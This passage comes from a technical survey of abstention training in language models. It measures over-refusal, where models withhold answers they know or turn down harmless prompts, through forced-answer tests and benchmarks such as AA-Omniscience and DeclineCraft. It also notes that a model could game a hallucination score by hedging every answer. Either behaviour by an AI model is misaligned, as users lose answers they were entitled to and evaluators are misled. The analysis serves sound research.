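Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain on unanswerable questions and then explain what is missing. These questions are clear but can't be answered from the information given. For example, one asks for the value of x² + y without defining y.

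They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. They then used GRPO on a mixture of about 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable questions, with these rewards:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | – | 1 |

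A small checking model compared each explanation with a reference, and replies in the required format earned one more point.

These rewards teach a model to detect defective questions, not gaps in its own knowledge, and they don't depend on whether the model contradicts itself. The bridge question has an answer, so the model would lose a point for saying "I don't know" even if all ten samples differed, but would lose nothing for giving a wrong year.

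The table shows results on about 2,900 test questions. The first two columns of figures are percentages of answerable questions, and the last two are percentages of unanswerable ones.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
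| Abstain-R1, no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The model learned to explain its abstentions, and 81% of those on unanswerable questions came with the right explanation. Removing the reward for explanations lowered its explanation score only from 55.1% to 50.2%, so fine-tuning accounted for much of this skill.

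The model trained to abstain answered 57.2% of answerable questions correctly, about ten percentage points fewer than the 67.5% for a model trained without unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but the model trained without unanswerable questions is a fairer baseline. The penalty for needless abstention prevented a larger loss of accuracy.

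Prompting a larger model is a serious alternative. With five worked examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-32B correctly explained the problem with 60% of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered 71% of the answerable ones.

### Asking again or passing the question on

A system can also try again after an abstention, before the user sees anything. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested this with its models, each trained with a different penalty for errors (λ). In a cascade, the system asks the most cautious model (λ = 10) first. If that model abstains, the system tries the models trained with penalties of 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn and uses the first answer it gets. In a self-cascade, the system asks the same model again until it gets an answer or reaches a limit.

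The table compares both methods with majority voting on competition mathematics. The limits marked "at most" are calculated from the published shares of correct answers.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 model, one answer | 88.6% | 11.4% | 1 |
| λ = 0 model, majority of 16 answers | 91.1% | at most 9.0% | 16 |
| Cascade of all five models | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.58 |
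| Cascade without the λ = 0 model | 88.5% | 6.9% | 1.53 |
| λ = 1 model, up to 16 attempts | 90.3% | at most 9.7% | 1.43 |

According to the abstract, both methods outperform majority voting, but here voting was slightly more accurate. The cascades' advantage is that they came close to voting's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries.

Including the last model in the cascade gives about 1.4 more right answers per hundred problems and 3.1 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. A developer who cares about errors should leave that model out and let the system abstain.

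Asking repeatedly has a similar drawback, because it in effect lowers the threshold for answering. On logic puzzles, allowing the λ = 1 model up to 64 attempts raised its right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%, but wrong answers also rose from about 3% to 7%. About 96% of the model's first answers were right, compared with only about 79% of the extra ones, because each new attempt is another chance to give a wrong answer.

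Both tests used problems that a model can solve by reasoning, so it may reason better on a new attempt. But another sample in the bridge example would come from the same 60, 30 and 10% split. When the model lacks the knowledge, a document search or a model trained on different text is more likely to help.

### Removing or softening single claims

Withholding a whole biography because one date is doubtful would discard many good facts, so a system can treat each claim separately. Most uncertainty measures can't score single claims without adaptation, as *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes, but agreement among samples can. *IUQ* (2026) starts from the share of sampled texts that entail a claim, which is similar to the sentence scores in *SelfCheckGPT*. If nine of ten sampled histories of the town say the bridge is steel and six say it opened in 1931,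 the claims score 0.9 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would keep the first claim and remove or soften the second.

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of editing GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. Their system split the answers into 11,705 claims and wrote a less precise version of each. It kept the original claim if the evidence supported it well enough, used the less precise version if only that had enough support, and removed the claim if neither did. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

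| Method | Claims kept | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 10,804 | 901 |
| Withholding whole answers | 7,365 | 7,236 | 129 |
| Removing claims | 10,823 | 10,690 | 133 |
| Removing or softening claims | 11,085 | 10,935 | 150 |

Removing single claims eliminated almost the same number of unsupported claims as withholding whole answers, but it lost only 114 supported claims, while withholding lost more than 3,500. Softening contributed much less, adding about 260 imprecise claims, most of them supported.

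The system scored claims against evidence, not by agreement among samples. Sample agreement would probably do worse, since it cannot detect consistent errors.

Goren and colleagues use the model's stated confidence instead. For each doubtful claim, the model writes less and less specific versions, and the system picks the most specific one whose confidence is above the threshold. Across five models and two benchmarks, this reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve, a measure of average risk, by up to 36% compared with removing claims.

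### Vague answers and grading

Partial answers create a loophole in grading. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not as a hallucination. A rubric in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) treats vague wrong answers the same way unless they contradict the reference or include a specific false detail. The distinction is reasonable, but a model could bring its HalluScore hallucination rate to zero by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer, without answering any more questions correctly.

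*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) has a separate label for evasive answers, which don't give the information requested. An example is replying only that William Crookes was active in the mid-19th century when asked what year an English chemist died. An evaluator should count such a reply as an abstention, so that vague replies lower coverage.

A less precise answer that still helps the user deserves some credit. Huang and colleagues give 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported less precise one and −1 for any unsupported claim. If the vote shares for the bridge are accurate, 1931 scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 points on average, and "in the 1930s" scores 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.44. But "in the twentieth century" would score 0.6, more than either, although it is almost useless. Goren and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much a claim narrows down the possibilities.

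### How readers respond to hedges

Earlier studies summarized in *U-Lens* (2026) found that expressed uncertainty affects how much people trust, agree with and rely on a model. Hedges help only if they are in the right places. In a user study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers first placed hedges on exactly the turns where the system was wrong. People then accepted 34% of those turns, down from 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly.

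When the system used entropy to place hedges automatically, 69% of the turns it hedged were wrong. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%. Acceptance of correct turns that it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, so a misplaced hedge could be almost as harmful to a user as an over-refusal. Acceptance of the errors it failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. None of the differences with automatic hedges was statistically significant, so these figures are only suggestive.

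The wording matters too. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compared the hedge words in two models' answers with how often the answers were right.

| Wording | Qwen: right | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 80% | 71% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 42% | 51% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28% | 30% |
| No hedge word | 59% | 61% |

The order is sensible, but the answers Qwen called "likely" were right only 42% of the time, which is less than a reader would expect. Qwen used no hedge word in 67% of its answers, and about 40% of those were wrong. A developer can correct this by choosing the hedge word based on the measured accuracy of similar answers instead of letting the model choose.

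## Measuring over-refusal and its cost

A low error rate does not show how many right answers a model has withheld. To count them, a developer has to find out what the model would have answered if it could not abstain.

### A test procedure

The test needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones users ask and that played no part in training. It has four steps:

1. Tell the model that it must answer every question, guessing if necessary, and mark the answers.
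2. Ask the same questions again, but let the system abstain as it would for users.
3. Among the withheld answers, count those that were right when forced (over-refusals) and those that were wrong (errors avoided).
4. Compare the system's error rate with that of other systems at the same coverage.

A single forced answer may be a lucky guess. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* describes a more careful way to find out what a model knows. The researchers drew 16 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5, added the model's most likely answer, and sorted the questions into four groups, from "highly known" to "unknown". They counted the two best-known groups as questions the model should answer. The over-refusal rate is then:

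over-refusal rate = known questions withheld / all known questions

A developer who trains a model to abstain should force answers from it both before and after the training. If the training destroys some of the model's knowledge, the trained model gets fewer forced answers right, so testing only that model counts fewer abstentions as over-refusals and misses the damage. Testing only the original model misses answers that the model learned during training but still withholds. Che and colleagues also forced answers from their collapsed models after training to show that the models had kept their knowledge.

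The number of known questions limits the precision of the measured over-refusal rate. If a model withholds 15% of 600 known questions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. With 100 known questions it is 3.6 points, too large to tell 15% from 20%.

### Pricing the lost answers

The invented results below are for a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right when it has to answer. Two training runs produced a moderate version and a cautious one. For simplicity, the example assumes that training changed only which answers the model withholds. Each score is the number of right answers minus λ times the number of wrong ones.

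| Version | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Errors avoided | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to answer | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 200 | −1,200 |
| Moderate | 510 | 130 | 90 | 270 | 380 | −75 |
| Cautious | 330 | 30 | 270 | 370 | 300 | 195 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The over-refusal rate is 15% for the moderate version and 45% for the cautious one. The moderate version does better when the penalty is 1 point per error. If the penalty rises to 4.5 points, it does worse than both the cautious version and a program that never answers.

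Choosing the cautious version over the moderate one loses 180 right answers and avoids 100 errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer may not know the exact penalty, but judging whether it is above or below 1.8 is easier than putting a number on it.

The error rates of the two versions aren't directly comparable because the versions answer different shares of the questions. The moderate version answers 64% and gets 20% of those wrong, while the cautious version answers 36% and gets 8% wrong. The developer can match the cautious version's coverage by using a confidence score to withhold another 280 of the moderate version's answers. Suppose 36 of the remaining 360 are wrong, or 10%. The cautious version's advantage then shrinks from 12 percentage points to less than 2, so most of it came from answering fewer questions.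 In a real comparison, some of the remaining gap could come from better answers. The decomposition used to evaluate TAPS measures that contribution separately.

### Scores that hide over-refusal

Suppose one model answers 5% of 2,000 questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 1 | 1,900 |
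| 80% | 1,440 | 160 | 400 |

The model with 5% coverage hallucinates far less, both per question and per answer, but it also gives 1,341 fewer right answers. It scores higher only if the penalty for an error is above about 8.4 points.

Tjandra and colleagues designed the accuracy-engagement distance to penalize both kinds of failure. It treats a model's results as a point on a graph, with wrong answers on one axis and right answers on the other, and measures how far that point is from a perfect result:

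distance = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

Here D is the number of questions, C the number of right answers and I the number of wrong ones. The distance is 0 if the model answers every question correctly and 1 if it answers every question incorrectly. In their example, a model that answers all 2,500 questions with 70% accuracy has a distance of 0.30. A model that answers only ten questions with the same accuracy has a distance of 0.71.

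The distance formula implicitly sets how much a wrong answer counts against a model relative to an abstention. A model that always abstains has C = I = 0 and a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71. If a model answers every question, its distance equals its error rate, so a model that answers everything with 29% accuracy gets the same 0.71. If correct answers instead earned 1 point and errors lost 1 point, the always-abstaining model would score 0 and the other would score −42 per 100 questions.

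The implied penalty can be calculated. Answering one more question, with probability p of being right, reduces the distance if:

p / (1 − p) > I / (D − C)

Under Chow's rule, answering is worthwhile if p/(1 − p) is above λ, so the ratio on the right acts as the penalty. It can never exceed 1, because the questions the model answered wrongly are only some of those it did not get right. The implied penalty is 130/490, or 0.27, for the moderate version above and 0.04 for the cautious version, where another error would hardly matter.

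The distance is 0.40 for the forced version, 0.36 for the moderate version and 0.47 for the cautious version. By this measure, the cautious version looks worse than the forced one, although it scores 100 points more with a penalty of 1. The distance works for detecting severe over-refusal, but a score with a stated penalty is better for a developer who considers errors serious.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) publish the ratio I/(D − C) as the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience*. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, which also include partly correct answers and abstentions. A model that always abstains gets a perfect rate of 0%. In one edition of the ranking published by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, so its low rate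 is weak evidence of its usefulness.

### Results for frontier models

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no access to documents or tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

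At launch, a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that no model came close to always abstaining. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

Scores have risen a lot since the launch, when the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and attributed it mainly to the model's accuracy. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* still reported scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the revised questions.

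The table separates right answers from wrong ones. Some of the percentages are calculated from published scores and rounded.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | launch | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | launch | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

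Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, Carbon is the better choice unless a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4% to Carbon's 11%. But it did not reach the top three in the main score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

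The benchmark has no forced-answer test, so these results do not measure over-refusal. Carbon left about 37% of the questions without a full answer, and the ranking does not show how many of those it could have got right. Fable's higher accuracy shows only that another model could answer more of the questions correctly. A second run in which every model has to answer would supply the missing figure.

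### Tests with unanswerable questions

Some benchmarks measure whether models abstain on questions that they cannot answer from the information they have. *AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The unanswerable ones have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or personal opinion, lack necessary details, or leave the user's intention unclear. For some of the mathematics and science sets, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted the information needed to solve them. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

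Average recall barely changed with model size across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The type of training mattered more. In tests of Tülu 3, whose developers published a version after each stage of training, fine-tuning and training on human preferences raised recall for most kinds of question, but reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then lowered it.

Two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, had recall 24% lower on average than the models they were built from, and recall also fell in mathematics. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made its answers more accurate but did not help it abstain. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. The researchers suspect the cause is rewards that favour definite answers.

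The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show similar patterns. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models and found no significant link between correct abstention and either model size or release date. In tests without documents, turning on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and increased it in none.

A model with high recall may also withhold right answers, so a benchmark needs answerable questions too. DeclineCraft has 300 unanswerable and 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft. Its document collection is a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. The unanswerable questions are about items added to the wiki after that date, such as copper horse armour. The collection contains the answers to the other 700. For each question, a search program retrieves five passages and adds them to the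 prompt.

Thakur and colleagues count an abstention as correct only if the response states that the model lacks the information. They count a claim that copper horse armour does not exist separately, as a premise denial, because a model with old information has no basis for that claim.

They also tested models trained to abstain, including Trust-Align 3B and Abstain-R1. The table compares Trust-Align 3B with two general-purpose models.

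| Model | Correct abstention, unanswerable questions | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 83.3% | 95.7% |

Before abstention training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly abstained on only 35.7% of unanswerable questions. The trained model, Trust-Align 3B, did clearly better on these but left more than half of the answerable questions unattempted. Compared with Trust-Align 3B, Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 18 fewer of the 300 unanswerable questions but attempted about 365 more of the 700 answerable ones.

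Gemma is about ten times larger and helped check the benchmark's questions, so the comparison does not show that abstention training is useless for a small model. Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves a model along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving that trade-off. Their results support this for the three trained models they tested, two with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

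Not every abstention on an answerable question was an over-refusal. The search program failed to retrieve the relevant passage for 9% of these questions, and a small model can misread a passage it does receive. Thakur and colleagues report that the trained models abstained on questions that other models got right, but counting over-refusals would require forcing the model that abstained to answer.

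### Irrelevant documents

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* measures over-refusal more directly. The researchers found which questions Qwen2.5-7B could answer without documents, then asked those questions again with different documents in the prompt. The table shows the share of these questions that the model then declined to answer.

| Version | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
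|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuned with irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

Adding ten irrelevant documents made the original model decline more than a third of the questions it knew the answers to. R-Tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it got wrong, nearly doubled that share. The R-Tuning model's over-refusal rate would have been about 10% in a test without documents.

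The version in the last row had irrelevant documents in its training prompts. The target reply was the correct answer for known questions and "I don't know" for the rest. This reduced over-refusal when all the documents were irrelevant, but the model declined to answer 17% of known questions even when one document contained the answer. It seems to have learned to give less weight to documents in general.

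Some of these refusals may have prevented errors. Irrelevant documents also misled the original model, which rarely answered known questions correctly with ten irrelevant documents in the prompt. If the researchers had forced it to answer with those documents, many of the refusals would probably have counted as justified. The user still loses an answer the model could have given without the search. A developer should therefore run the forced-answer test both with and without documents, to see whether the loss comes from the model's caution or from the search results.

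As a remedy, the researchers also propose a two-stage system that first compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to judge whether the model already knows the answer. Only if the model appears not to know does the system apply a threshold for abstaining. They tested this with ten irrelevant documents on the version from the last row. The over-refusal rate was 46.2% with a threshold on uncertainty alone and 17.6% with the two-stage system. The share of questions that got a right answer or a justified refusal rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. The test is idealized, since a real search would often find something relevant.

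### When an "Unknown" option changes the result

How a test offers abstention can also affect how often a model abstains. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem listed some statements and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. The researchers then asked the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option.

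When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it for 35% of the problems on average, and their accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. The added option made little difference on four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed it and asked the declined problems again, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers call this effect abstention inflation.

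Part of that 66% is luck. If a model guesses between two options whenever it can't determine the answer, 66% accuracy means that it guessed on about two-thirds of the problems. Whether it should have answered depends on the penalty for errors. Adding "Unknown" removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones per hundred problems (calculated from the published rates), so it lowers the score if each error loses 1 point but raises it if each error loses 4.5.

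Ling and colleagues argue that the models imitate abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. Their most striking evidence is that the effect hardly changed when they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". But one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. That model may have been uncertain and used the only option that could express it.

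"Unknown" can also be a substantive answer to this kind of problem, meaning that the statements neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Both problem sets originally included problems whose correct label was "Unknown", but the researchers left these out of the main test. When they prompted the models to explain their abstentions, the explanations cited the problem rather than the model's own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Some of the apparent over-refusals may therefore be ordinary reasoning errors. This would also help explain why the effect nearly disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where "Unknown" has no such logical meaning.

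Even so, changing the list of options removed a quarter of the right answers. A developer should test the exact wording users will see, then repeat the test with a different way of offering the option to abstain. If the over-refusal rate changes a lot, it depends on the prompt as well as on what the model knows.

### Effects on safety refusals

Training a model to say "I don't know" could also make it refuse more requests on safety grounds. Researchers test for unnecessary safety refusals with prompt sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like a question about how to kill a computer process. The abstention-training experiments described above tested models on factual questions, mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, so they don't show whether the training changes safety refusals.

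Training a model to abstain when it may be wrong may also make it refuse more requests as harmful, since Gao and colleagues' model began to abstain on reasoning problems too after training on factual questions. But a model that declines a reasoning problem because it may be wrong won't necessarily judge more requests harmful.

A developer can check by running the model on one of these sets before and after abstention training, along with prompts it should refuse. The developer should also sort the refusals by the reason given, since keywords alone cannot separate safety refusals from abstentions for lack of knowledge.
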